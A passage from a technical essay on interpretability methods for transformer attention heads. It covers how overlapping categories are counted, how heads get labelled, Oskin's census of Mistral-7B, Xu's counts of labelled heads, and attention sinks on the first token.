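For the second "had", this gives 1.40 − 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.95. Four categories require up to 15 terms and six require up to 63. Stopping after the pairs can badly undercount. For example, the start token's own query gives its full weight of 1 to a key that is first, current and identical, so the single shares add up to 3, subtracting the three pairs leaves 0, and adding the triple overlap brings the total back to 1. Anyone who has the attention weights can get the same answer more easily from a union mask.

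A fixed priority order keeps the categories separate. Each key goes to the first category on the list that it matches, which gives every category an exclusive share:

$$E_c = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\, M_c(i,j) \prod_{d \text{ before } c} \bigl(1 - M_d(i,j)\bigr)$$

The exclusive shares always add up to *S*. Oskin's census of Mistral-7B likewise gives each key only one category. The drawback is that a category's share can depend on the order in which the categories are counted, as it did for the previous token.

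Priority also differs from the detector's option to exclude the first token, which rescales the remaining attention. In the example, exclusion leaves 0.10 of the attention for "she" and 0.50 for "had", a total of 0.60. The previous token receives 0.30 of this, so the previous-token score is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, compared with an exclusive share of 0.15.

Equal splitting avoids choosing an order by dividing each weight among all the categories that match it:

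$$F_c = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\, \frac{M_c(i,j)}{\max\bigl(1, \sum_d M_d(i,j)\bigr)}$$

The result equals the average of the exclusive shares over every possible order, but it depends on how many categories the list contains. Adding a category for keys one to five tokens back lowers the previous-token share from 0.30 to 0.20, because the new category takes a portion of every weight on a previous token. A split share also does not correspond to a definite set of keys, so nobody can check it by looking at where the attention goes.

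Another option is to report every intersection, that is, the attention on keys that match exactly a given combination of categories. The example has five:

| Exact combination | Share |
|---|---|
| First only | 0.250 |
| First and previous | 0.450 |
| Previous and identical | 0.150 |
| Identical and current | 0.125 |
| None | 0.025 |

All the other results can be calculated from the share of attention in each combination of categories, so a reader who prefers a different order for assigning overlaps can apply it without rerunning the model. But six categories allow 64 combinations per head, or 65,536 numbers for a model with 1,024 heads. Most would be zero, and a report can merge the smallest ones.

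Lower and upper bounds condense the intersections to two numbers per category. The upper bound is the raw share. The lower bound counts only keys that match no other category:

$$L_c = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\, M_c(i,j) \prod_{d \neq c} \bigl(1 - M_d(i,j)\bigr)$$

A category reaches its upper bound when it comes first in the priority order and its lower bound when it comes last. The bounds are honest but can be very wide, and different categories cannot all reach their upper bounds together if they share keys. The rules give these results for the example:

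| Category | Raw | Order: first, previous, identical, current | Order: first, current, identical, previous | Equal split | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.4750 | 0.250 to 0.700 |
| Previous | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.3000 | 0 to 0.600 |
| Identical | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0.1375 | 0 to 0.275 |
| Current | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0 to 0.125 |
| Total | 1.700 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.9750 | |

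The current token's lower bound is 0 only because the identical-token category also includes the current token. If that category excludes self-matches, as it does in the detector, the current-token share is 0.125 under every counting rule. It is better to remove an overlap like this by changing the definitions than to rely on the counting rule to handle it. The other overlaps here depend on the text, and no simple change of definition removes them without discarding real matches.

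### What to report

A useful report gives the structured share, the residual, the raw and exclusive share of each category, and the priority order. The raw share is all the attention a category's keys receive, and the exclusive share is the part not already counted in the categories before it. A large gap between the two, such as 0.60 against 0.15 for the previous token, means that the order matters. The largest intersections show which overlaps cause the gap. All of these numbers have to cover the same queries, or the exclusive shares and the residual will not add up to 1.

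The right counting order depends on the question. Counting the positional categories first shows how much attention token identity accounts for beyond position, because the identical-token share then includes only attention that hasn't already been counted. Reversing the order shows how much position accounts for beyond token identity. If a conclusion holds in both orders, it doesn't depend on how the overlap is assigned.

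The structured share needs a baseline because adding categories can raise it but never lower it. In the example, a head with even attention would have a structured share of 0.875, since the categories cover both of the keys available to "she" and three of the four available to "had". The measured 0.975 is not much higher. Longer texts leave more room for a difference because the baseline is lower. If the categories are the first, current, previous and identical tokens, and the repetition rate is 0.005 as before, even attention gives a structured share of about 19 percent at 64 tokens and 2.5 percent at 1,024. Adding every key up to 64 tokens back as a category would raise the baseline at 64 tokens to 100 percent, and every head would have that same share.

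### Labels on whole heads

The same problem arises when researchers label heads instead of dividing up attention. The mlxterp tutorial labels 510 heads as first-token, 22 as current-token and 12 as previous-token, which adds up to 544 labels for a model with only 512 heads. The tutorial does not list the overlaps, but between 20 and 34 heads must have at least two labels. The number is 20 if 12 heads have all three labels and every head has at least one, and 34 if no head has all three and two heads have none.

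The short test sentence makes a head more likely to get two labels. mlxterp scores each pattern separately and can give each one its own threshold, according to its *Attention Visualization Guide*. A sample function in the guide measures attention to the current token by averaging the diagonal of the attention pattern. The start token can attend only to itself, so on a ten-token text it adds 0.10 to this average for every head. A head then passes a threshold of 0.30 if the other nine queries average just 0.22. If the head gives nearly all of its attention to the start token, the second token's query also adds about 0.10 to the head's previous-token score.

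Separate thresholds can hide a head's largest category. One example in the guide uses a threshold of 0.5 for the previous token and 0.3 for the first token. A head that scores 0.45 for the previous token and 0.35 for the first would be labelled only as a first-token head.

A head can also get two labels by splitting its attention between keys in different categories, even if no key belongs to both. If no key belonged to two categories and all scores covered the same queries, a head's shares would add up to at most 1. A threshold of 0.3 would then allow up to three labels per head, and a threshold above 0.5 would allow only one.

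Counts of labelled heads don't distinguish these two causes. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) tested BERT's 144 heads separately for four roles: attending to nearby tokens, to grammatically related tokens, to tokens in the same sentence and to special marker tokens. They assigned a role when a head's score, equivalent to selectivity, averaged significantly above 3 over 1,000 inputs. They repeated this on four versions of BERT, each trained further for a different language task. On average, 71 percent of the heads with a grammatical role also had the nearby-token role, ranging from 42 to 89 percent. Pande and colleagues explain this overlap by noting that grammatically related words are often close together. If so, many heads received both labels for the same attention weights, and the labels alone cannot show whether a head follows grammar or distance.

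The head that Luger and colleagues found joining the pieces of split words and years is an example of the other cause, because it also attends from each line break to an earlier one. The head's internal vectors form a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours, which suggests that they are distinct. Joining split words and years counts here as previous-token attention, while linking line breaks counts as identical-token attention, so the head's largest category would depend on how many split words, years and line breaks the test text contained.

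### One label or several

Some researchers give each head only its highest-scoring label. The counts then add up to the number of heads, and Xu finds this approach useful when the categories are roughly balanced, but they often aren't. In the three models in Xu's panel with about a billion active parameters, the first token is the top category for between 54 and 78 percent of heads. In the mlxterp tutorial, at least 476 heads have only a first-token label, so this approach would count at least 93 percent of the model's heads as first-token heads, however it labeled the rest.

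A single label can hide a head's most important function. Head 14 in layer 11 of Pythia 410M has a first-token selectivity of 287 and an induction selectivity of 124, so its best label is "first token". Assuming the baseline Xu seems to have used, roughly half of its attention goes to the first token and a fifth to a third goes to the induction target. Removing this head alone halved the model's accuracy on Xu's induction test. The full model scored only 3.7 percent, so the loss was less than two percentage points, but it shows that the induction label matters.

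Xu therefore also screens every head for one category at a time, ignoring its other scores. In Pythia 410M, this found 11 heads with an induction selectivity of at least 50, and removing all 11 reduced the test accuracy to zero. This method is better for finding every head that may contribute to a function. But adding the counts from several screens gives a misleading picture of the whole model, because the same head can be counted more than once.

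Screens can also label a head too narrowly. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, looked for heads in GPT-2 small that detect repeated tokens. Head 0 in layer 3 qualified at first because it gave an earlier copy of the token 0.277 of its attention, 51 times what it gave a random earlier token. Balogh then fixed the text length at 200 tokens and tested tokens that had not appeared before. For every such token, the head still gave more than a tenth of its attention to the earlier text, as did ordinary heads used for comparison. Balogh concluded that the head attends to earlier text in general and removed the label.

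But a head with no preference among earlier tokens would give a copy about as much attention as any other token, so the new label doesn't explain the 51-fold difference. Yamagiwa and colleagues still list the head as a duplicate-token head. Both descriptions may be correct if the head attends to a copy when there is one and otherwise spreads its attention over the earlier text.

After this correction, Balogh had three repeated-token heads, 11 previous-token heads and 16 induction heads, with no head in more than one group. This result differs from the mlxterp tutorial's partly because the categories differ. Nearly all of the tutorial's double labels come from its first-token category, which Balogh's classification does not include. Balogh's classification also leaves 114 of the 144 heads unlabelled. The lack of overlap therefore applies to those three tests and does not show that each head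 has only one pattern.

Even a small overlap between groups can change a conclusion about what heads do. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. When they took the top 2 percent of heads for each type, seven of their 12 models had no heads in both groups, and the others had an overlap of 5 to 15 percent. However, in most models the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so larger groups would share more heads.

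Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top induction heads, including any that were also function-vector heads. This reduced the models' accuracy on tasks learned from examples more than removing random heads did. They then repeated the test but kept the top 2 percent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. The second test is like the lower bound for an attention category, because heads in both groups count for neither. It indicates that most of the drop in the first test came from removing the shared heads.

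## Whole-model counts

The methods described so far score one head at a time. To describe a whole model, a researcher can pool the attention weights of all its heads, or label each head and count the labels. Oskin pooled the weights of Mistral-7B, while Xu counted labels in models with 51 million or more parameters. Almost every head looks like a mixture of patterns in the pooled weights, while many heads look like specialists when labeled, and much of that difference comes from the methods.

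### The census of Mistral-7B

Oskin ran all 1,024 heads on 100 windows of 2,048 tokens each from four Project Gutenberg novels. The census uses 102,400 of the 204,800 tokens as queries, but Oskin does not specify which half. The choice matters a little because the census counts the first 64 positions of each window as sinks, so queries at those positions can attend only to sinks.

The broad class of sinks described earlier receives 59.8 percent of all attention mass. For each head and query, Oskin set this attention aside and sorted the rest into categories.

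The published shares for the other categories are shares of what remains. Since 40.2 percent remains, multiplying a published share by 0.402 gives the share of all attention. For the previous token, the calculation is

$$0.081 \times (1 - 0.598) = 0.081 \times 0.402 = 0.033$$

This works because Oskin pooled the attention of all heads before dividing. It would not work for an average of the heads' separate shares. Applied to every category, it gives the last column here:

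| Where the attention lands | Share of non-sink attention | Share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks | | 59.8% |
| Current token | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Previous token | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% | 5.1% |
| Content tokens, 65 or more back | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Function tokens, 65 or more back | 17.3% | 7.0% |
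| Induction target, matched on the token | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Induction target, matched on an internal vector | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Earlier identical token | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Token before an earlier identical token | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Number or format token | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Start of a sentence or paragraph | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Function tokens include commas and articles. Oskin treats distant function tokens as the residual because they match none of the named operations. The second induction row covers targets found by comparing the model's internal vectors in a middle layer, so the two tokens need not be identical.

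The five rows for keys within 64 tokens add up to 52.5 percent of non-sink attention, or 21 percent of all attention. The four induction and identical-token rows add up to 5.9 percent, or 2.4 percent of all attention.

### Keys that fit two categories

The published shares add up to 99.9 percent, or 100 percent allowing for rounding, so the census counts each weight once. But many keys fit more than one row. Another "the" five tokens back is both an identical token and a key two to eight tokens back, and the same name 200 tokens back is both an identical token and distant content. Oskin removes sinks first but doesn't say which of the other categories takes priority.

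The distance bands cover every key within 64 tokens, and the content and function rows together cover nearly everything further back. If all these rows had taken priority, almost nothing would have been left for identical tokens. Token identity must therefore take priority over at least some of them, unless Oskin divided the weights between categories.

If identical tokens are counted before all the distance rows, the 1.5 percent includes every earlier copy outside the sinks. If the nearby bands are counted first, it includes only copies at least 65 tokens back, and the true share of identical tokens is higher. The same uncertainty affects induction targets. The previous-token share is less affected because it overlaps with the token-identity categories only where a token repeats immediately or after one other token.

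The paper's text refers to twelve named operations, but its table has thirteen, not counting the distant function tokens. One passage includes newlines among these tokens, although the sink definition removes every newline.

### Why 64 percent and 10 percent are both correct

Adding the sinks, the previous token and earlier identical tokens gives

$$59.8 + 3.3 + 0.6 = 63.7$$

so these three categories cover about 64 percent of all attention. If the sinks are left out, the previous token and earlier identical tokens cover 8.1 + 1.5 = 9.6 percent of what remains.

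These three categories account for 64 percent of a typical row of attention weights, a useful figure for someone who wants to approximate the whole row. Of the attention that heads give to other keys, 9.6 percent follows the two simple patterns. That figure is more useful to someone who wants to know what information the heads are moving.

Sinks make up 94 percent of the 64 percent total, so the total provides little evidence that previous-token or identical-token attention is common. The 9.6 percent figure does not mean that the rest of non-sink attention is complicated, because another 44 percent of non-sink attention goes to the current token and to keys 2 to 64 tokens back.

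Nor is 64 percent the combined share of the *first* token, the previous token and identical tokens. Oskin does not report the first token separately, and the sink class contains keys of several kinds:

- **The first 64 positions.** These receive some attention even from a head with no preferences. In a window of 2,048 tokens, even attention would give them about 14 percent, averaged over all queries, or 4 percent if the queries all come from the second half.
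- **Newlines.** In layer 2, the internal vectors of the start token and the first newline are more than 600 times as long as the median token's. Those of later newlines are about the normal length. By this measure only the first newline resembles the start token, but the census removes them all.
- **Heavily attended keys.** Any key with more than 5 percent of a window's attention counts as a sink, whether it attracts attention for no apparent reason or because many later tokens refer to it. A character's name could in principle qualify.

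The broad definition of sink attention also includes some attention that follows simple patterns. For example, attention to the previous token counts as sink attention when that token is a newline, so the 3.3 percent for the previous token is a lower bound on its share of all attention.

The definition of a sink could also be broader. Oskin argues that distant function tokens behave much like sinks, because heads attend to them without using their content. Counting them as sinks would raise the sink share from 59.8 to 66.8 percent of all attention. The previous token and earlier identical tokens would then receive 11.6 percent of the remaining attention instead of 9.6 percent. This change matters less than the decision to include or exclude sinks.

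### Variation between layers and heads

The sink share varies greatly between layers: it is 84 percent in layer 2 but 35 to 39 percent in layers 0 and 13. The split of the remaining attention varies much less. When Oskin groups the layers by depth, keys within 64 tokens receive 48 to 57 percent of the non-sink attention in every group, and distant content receives 18 to 19 percent.

A pattern's share of all attention can therefore change a lot from layer to layer just because the sink share changes. If the previous token received 8.1 percent of the non-sink attention in both layer 2 and layer 13, it would receive 1.3 percent of all attention in layer 2 and about 5 percent in layer 13.

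Pooling also gives some heads more influence than others. Each head has the same total attention, but a head that puts 90 percent of it on sinks adds one seventh as much to the non-sink total as a head that puts 30 percent there. In Mistral-7B, 323 of the 1,024 heads account for half of the non-sink attention, and 619 account for four fifths. The middle column of the table therefore reflects these heads more than the average head.

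The census covers one model reading novels. Oskin notes that the sink share and the share of distant content depend on the 2,048-token window length. Longer windows contain more keys that are more than 64 tokens away, and the first 64 positions make up a smaller fraction of the text. Code and tables would probably give different results, because tokens repeat more regularly in them than in novels.

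### How mixed the heads are

In Oskin's census, the median head's largest category accounts for 23 percent of the head's non-sink attention. If the head had the average sink share, that would be 9 percent of all its attention.

By this measure Oskin classifies one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. Counting distant function tokens as a category moves 73 heads from diffuse to mixed but adds no pure ones. The largest categories are:

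| Largest category | Heads |
|---|---|
| Distant content | 490 |
| Previous token | 214 |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 208 |
| Current token | 69 |
| All others | 43 |

Keys two to eight tokens back are missing from the top of this list, although they hold more of the pooled non-sink attention than any other nearby category. This is probably because Oskin ranks each of the seven distances as a separate category within a head. A head that spread its attention evenly over the previous eight tokens would then have eight small categories instead of one large one.

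The purity figures are low partly because these categories are narrow. When Oskin merges them into four families, 191 heads become nearly pure local heads. Another 159 divide their attention between two families, and 674 attend to both nearby keys and distant content and function tokens. About four fifths of the heads are therefore still mixtures.

The mixing extends even to heads that Oskin selected for a particular behaviour. Oskin searched each half of the novels separately for heads that read from earlier copies of the current token. Each search selected 16 heads, and 13 were selected both times. When sinks are excluded, head 0 in layer 18 gives 51 percent of its attention to tokens that follow an earlier copy, but seven of the 13 heads give no more than 11 percent to earlier copies and the tokens after them combined.

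Sinks also seem to receive part of a query's attention more often than nearly all of it. In three quarters of heads, less than 23 percent of queries put at least 90 percent of their attention on sinks. Since the average sink share is near 60 percent, many queries must put a large weight on sinks and smaller weights on other keys.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied what the heads of GPT-2 small write to the residual stream, rather than where they attend. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's internal vectors into components that are easier to interpret. For each of the 144 heads, it examined the ten components to which the head contributed most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90 percent of the heads perform at least two tasks. The paper warns that a small sample of components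 could hide a common theme, so some of these heads may have a single task. It checked one head with several apparent roles by building a separate test set for two of its tasks and removing the outputs of the heads in that layer.

### Xu's counts of labelled heads

Xu's labels require a selectivity above 30, or about 11 percent of the attention from the last token of a test sequence. For three models, Xu first ranked the heads by how varied their outputs were across the test sequences, added up over training, and labelled only those at the top of the ranking:

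| Label | GPT-2-style, 124M (top 30 of 144) | Pythia 160M (top 30 of 144) | Pythia 410M (top 80 of 384) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 9 | 9 | 25 |
| Current token | 14 | 11 | 18 |
| Induction | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| First token | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| None | 2 | 2 | 15 |

Xu concludes from these counts that 17 to 19 percent of heads do "identifiable specialized computation", and that this fraction stays constant as models grow. The paper gives totals of 28, 27 and 65 labelled heads. The totals for the two Pythia models differ by one from those in the table.

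The fraction is constant mostly because of the cutoff. The top 30 of 144 heads and the top 80 of 384 are each 20.8 percent of their model's heads, so the fraction could not have been higher. Between 81 and 93 percent of the selected heads received a label, which works out to between 17 and 19 percent of all heads.

Xu's whole-model figures are much higher. In the 124-million-parameter model, 29 of the 144 heads (20.1 percent) have the first-token label. None of these is in the top 30, where 28 other heads have labels, so at least 57 heads (40 percent) have a label. In Pythia 410M, the first-token label alone applies to at least 70 percent of heads.

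Xu offers a second calculation in support of the constant fraction, the share of heads whose induction selectivity is higher than the noise floor for random targets. This share is 18.1 percent in Pythia 160M and 18.5 percent in Pythia 410M, but 25.8 percent in Pythia 1B, 4.7 percent in OLMo 1B and 27.3 percent in OLMoE, a model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Xu therefore limits the claim to similar models within one family. The agreement between the two smaller models may also be a coincidence, since a head can exceed the noise floor for induction while its main pattern is something else.

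First-token labels are most common in the larger models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, counted them in every layer of three models with about a billion active parameters. The table adds the numbers of previous-token and induction heads with a selectivity of at least 50:

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| First-token label | 74 (57.8%) | 207 (80.9%) | 194 (75.8%) |
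| Previous-token heads | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Induction heads | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The other paper gives slightly lower first-token figures, 54 percent for Pythia 1B and 78 percent for OLMo 1B, and doesn't explain the difference. The layer-by-layer counts in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* add up to the higher figures.

Only three models, Pythia 410M, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, have the first-token label on at least 70 percent of their heads. In such models the label does little to distinguish one head from another. BERT has a similar imbalance toward special marker tokens. Pande and colleagues found that 73 percent of its heads, averaged over four tasks, had the role of attending to these tokens, and that very few heads had no role.

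None of the three larger models has a first-token head in layers 0 or 1, while in Mistral-7B, 35 to 39 percent of the attention in layer 0 goes to sinks. The models, texts and definitions all differ. Oskin's sinks include newlines and 63 early positions besides the first, so sink attention in an early layer need not be attention to the first token.

The number of heads with a label is a poor measure of how much attention follows the pattern. In OLMo 1B, 80.9 percent of heads have a first-token label. If each of them gave the first token only slightly more than the required 11 percent of its attention, that token would receive about 9 percent of the model's attention from them. The heads would have the same labels if they gave it nearly all their attention, but it would then receive about 80 percent.

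The smallest model in Xu's panel shows that a specialised head may give most of its attention to positions other than its target. The model has 51 million parameters and 128 heads, and Xu trained it to recall a codeword mentioned earlier in a story. It was too small for the usual induction test, so Xu measured attention to the codeword instead. In one training run, four heads in layer 0 gave the codeword between 14 and 27 percent of their attention, which was 42 to 95 times what they gave the average other position. Removing all four reduced accuracy on the task from 84 to 15 percent.

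### Why labels look purer than attention mass

The 2024 study of a two-layer model went furthest in giving each head a clear description. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* sorted the model's 16 heads into these types:

| Type | Heads |
|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 |
| Current token | 1 |
| Induction | 2 |
| Brackets and other paired expressions | 3 |
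| Other common word sequences | 8 |

The paired expressions include quotation marks and constructions such as "neither … nor". The word sequences include phrases such as "years ago" and expressions with a gap, such as "prevent … from". Only five of the 16 heads therefore have a positional or token-identity label.

For each head, the study took the 1,000 tokens for which that head mattered most. It tested each token for an induction pattern, then a paired expression, then a known sequence with a gap, and finally an ordinary word sequence, mostly by looking at the key with the largest weight. By the end of training, these patterns explained almost all the sampled tokens, though some heads required manual inspection.

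A head could count as "explained" even if the pattern didn't account for most of its attention. The final test accepted any sequence that ran from the most-attended key to the next token and occurred at least twice in the sample, however small the weight on that key. The bracket test didn't require the head to attend to the opening bracket at all.

The label also required only that one pattern explain more of the tokens than any other, so 30 percent could be enough. Three heads have the same label, but the automatic test for paired expressions explained 98 percent of the sampled tokens for head 5 in layer 1, 43 percent for head 3 in layer 1, and 23 percent for head 7 in layer 0. The researchers inspected the remaining tokens for head 7 and judged that many were paired expressions the test had missed. They also describe this head's attention as more diffuse than that of the other two.

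A hypothetical head shows how much the choice of queries and the treatment of sinks can change the result. Suppose it reads 1,000 tokens of prose, 50 of which have an induction target. For those 50 queries, it puts 0.80 of its attention on the target and 0.20 on sinks. For the other 950, it puts 0.70 on sinks and 0.30 on nearby tokens.

| What is measured | Sinks | Nearby tokens | Induction targets |
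|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 67.5% | 28.5% | 4.0% |
| Non-sink attention | | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Attention when a target exists | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The same head is a sink head by its total attention, a local head once sinks are excluded, and an induction head on queries that have an induction target. Oskin's census corresponds to the middle row. Tests like Xu's, in which every query has an induction target, correspond to the last row. A sample of the tokens for which the head matters most would also correspond to the last row if those tokens were the 50 with a target.

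Using only the largest weight exaggerates purity further, because attention to all other keys then doesn't affect the label. Selectivity also favours single keys. A head can pass the threshold with a small weight on one key in a long text, as shown earlier, but may fail it with half its attention spread over a band of 64 keys.

A head's label can still match its distribution of attention mass when the labeling requirement is strict and the weights are concentrated. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models, called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90 percent of the time. That position was always the previous or next token. Each such head's largest weight averaged more than 0.8, so these heads put most of their attention on one key. Oskin found only one nearly pure head among the 1,024 in Mistral-7B, and came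 close to the older descriptions only by merging all nearby distances into one category.

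## Attention to the first token

The first token of a text usually receives more attention than any other category of key. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2 Medium it received 52 percent of all attention and had the largest weight for 76 percent of query-head pairs, each pair being one query in one head. The token's meaning can hardly account for so much attention, because in some models it only marks the start of the text, and in GPT-2 it is whatever word the text begins with.

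### Why the weight goes there

A query's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Under the causal mask, the first token is the only key that every query can attend to. To test whether the mask causes attention to concentrate there, Kaul and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model without the mask among the first ten tokens. Attention still concentrated on a single token, but on the fifth instead of the first.

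In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head changes a token's internal vector a lot after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere. Because apostrophes are rare, nearly all of the head's attention mass would fall on the start token, and it would be classified by that measure as a first-token head.

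If surplus attention causes the sink, a model that needs an output at fewer positions should have a weaker sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* trained small eight-layer models to look up a value planted in a text. Models that also had to predict every other token gave the first token 31.6 percent of their attention on average, while models trained only on the final answer gave it 4.9 percent and retrieved the answer about as often. The size of this gap is uncertain because the three runs that predicted every token gave 46, 9 and 41 percent. The paper also reports a sink of 9.5 percent on fairly predictable text and 43.8 percent on text with more random tokens, but it used only one run for each, and the difference is slightly smaller than the spread among the three repeated runs.

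Barbero and colleagues argue that the sink is also useful. Every attention layer mixes the tokens' vectors, and in a deep model with a long text the vectors can become too similar to tell apart. Heads that put their weight on the start token slow this mixing. When the researchers changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if the start token was missing. But removing that token also gives the model an unusual input, which may explain some of the difference.

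A head that attends mostly to the first token can still affect the model's output. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) found heads in the last two layers of Gemma-2 9B that attend mainly to the start token and the current token but directly affect the model's answers to arithmetic problems.

### How the first token becomes distinctive

The first token can attend only to itself, so each head's output there is a single value vector. At later positions the output is an average of several value vectors, which is usually shorter because they point in different directions. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, give a simple model of this. If every value vector has length 1 and two different ones have an average dot product of *ρ*, the expected squared length of the output is

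$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o_i\rVert^2 = \rho + (1-\rho)\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}^2$$

For the first token, the sum is 1, so the output has length 1. For a query that divides its attention evenly among four keys, the sum is 0.25. With *ρ* = 0.25, the typical length is then about 0.66.

In Llama 3.1 8B, without a start token, the first layer's attention output has an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. In Llama 3.2 1B, the lengths at the first two positions differ by only 1 percent, so length alone would only weakly distinguish them. Peng and colleagues add that the output at the first position has a more consistent direction, because no other tokens mix into it.

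The multilayer perceptrons then amplify the difference. In Llama 2, Yona and colleagues found that the first attention layer separates first tokens from later ones, and that a single neuron in a later layer responds by adding very large values to the first token's internal vector. Switching off this neuron made the vector much shorter. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction after two layers, whatever the token is.

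The model rescales each internal vector before it computes keys and values, so the first token's long internal vector does not produce a long key. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key and value are both much shorter than average. The key attracts attention because it points in a similar direction to most queries. Because the value is short, this attention adds little to the head's output, and setting the value to zero barely reduces performance, according to Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*.

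An experiment by Gu and colleagues indicates that the short value vector helps determine where the sink forms. They trained small models in which each head had an extra, learned key with a fixed value vector. When that vector was zero, 73 percent of heads had a sink at the extra key and none had one at the first token. When it had length 20, 1.5 percent had a sink at the extra key and 26 percent had one at the first token. The models predicted text equally well in both cases.

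The first token can still contribute to the output when attention to it is "nearly harmless". In one layer of a robot-control model, *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) measured an average weight of 0.78 on the start token and 0.11 on all the words of the instruction. The start token's value vector had length 0.73, against a median of 6.19 for the words, so the product of weight and length is roughly 0.57 for the start token and 0.69 for the words.

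### Three measures of the same sink

The most widely used measure is the sink metric of Gu and colleagues, the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold *ε*. For a text of *T* tokens and a model with *H* heads in all, it is

$$\bar a^{(h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a^{(h)}_{i1}, \qquad \text{Sink}_\epsilon = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\bar a^{(h)} > \epsilon\right]$$

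where the bold 1 equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The usual threshold is 0.3, with texts of 64 tokens.

The result depends on both choices even if the head's preference for the first token doesn't change. Suppose that a head's score for the first token always makes its exponential 30 times that of any other key. The query at position *i* then gives the first token a weight of 30/(29 + *i*), which averages as follows:

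| Text length | Average weight on the first token | Average under even attention | Ratio | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.541 | 0.074 | 7.3 | 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 |
| 256 | 0.266 | 0.024 | 11.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.007 | 14.3 | 0.1 |

In the small trained models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, the first token's share of attention also fell, from 31.6 percent at 96 tokens to 12.6 percent at 768. But it rose from about 7 times to about 16 times the share that even attention would give it over the same queries.

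The second measure, mean mass, is the average weight on the first token over all heads and queries. Unlike the sink metric, it distinguishes a head that averages 0.31 from one that averages 0.99. The third measure, the top-key rate, is the share of query-head pairs in which the first token has the largest weight. That weight can be small, such as 0.05 when the head gives 0.01 to each of 95 other tokens.

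These measures are easy to confuse. Kaul and colleagues report a drop in "attention proportion" from 65 to 3.3 percent in their abstract, but define both numbers as top-key rates in their results. They give both measures for a smaller model, where the top-key rate was 53 percent and the mean mass was 46 percent.

### Shares in different models

The figures for GPT-2 small come from Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. They used 40-token texts and counted only the later queries, in the eight layers where they expected a strong sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues, who measured a model with 15 billion parameters.

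| Model | Measure | First token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Mean mass, 8 of 12 layers | 56% | Ran-Milo and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Medium | Mean mass | 52% | Kaul and colleagues |
| 15-billion-parameter model | Mean mass | 46.7% | Qiu and colleagues |
| The same, highest layer | Mean mass | 83% | Qiu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Mean mass, a typical prompt | almost 80% | Barbero and colleagues |
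| GPT-2 Medium | Top-key rate | 76% | Kaul and colleagues |
| Llama models | Top-key rate | up to 98% | Kaul and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Heads above 0.3 | 93.7% | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Heads above 0.3 | 90.3% | Peng and colleagues |

Barbero and colleagues also report that 80 percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks. That is a share of heads, and it matches the "almost 80 percent" of attention mass only by coincidence. Most of the mean shares of attention mass are near half, as is the 59.8 percent that Oskin measured for a broader class of sinks in Mistral-7B.

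It is unclear whether larger models have larger sinks. Barbero and colleagues predict that they do, because deeper models mix information more. Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models and found that the top-key rate rose from 49 percent at 60 million parameters to 65 percent at 1.4 billion, but they also trained the larger models for more steps than the smallest. Gu and colleagues compared five families of published models and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia.

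### What changes the share

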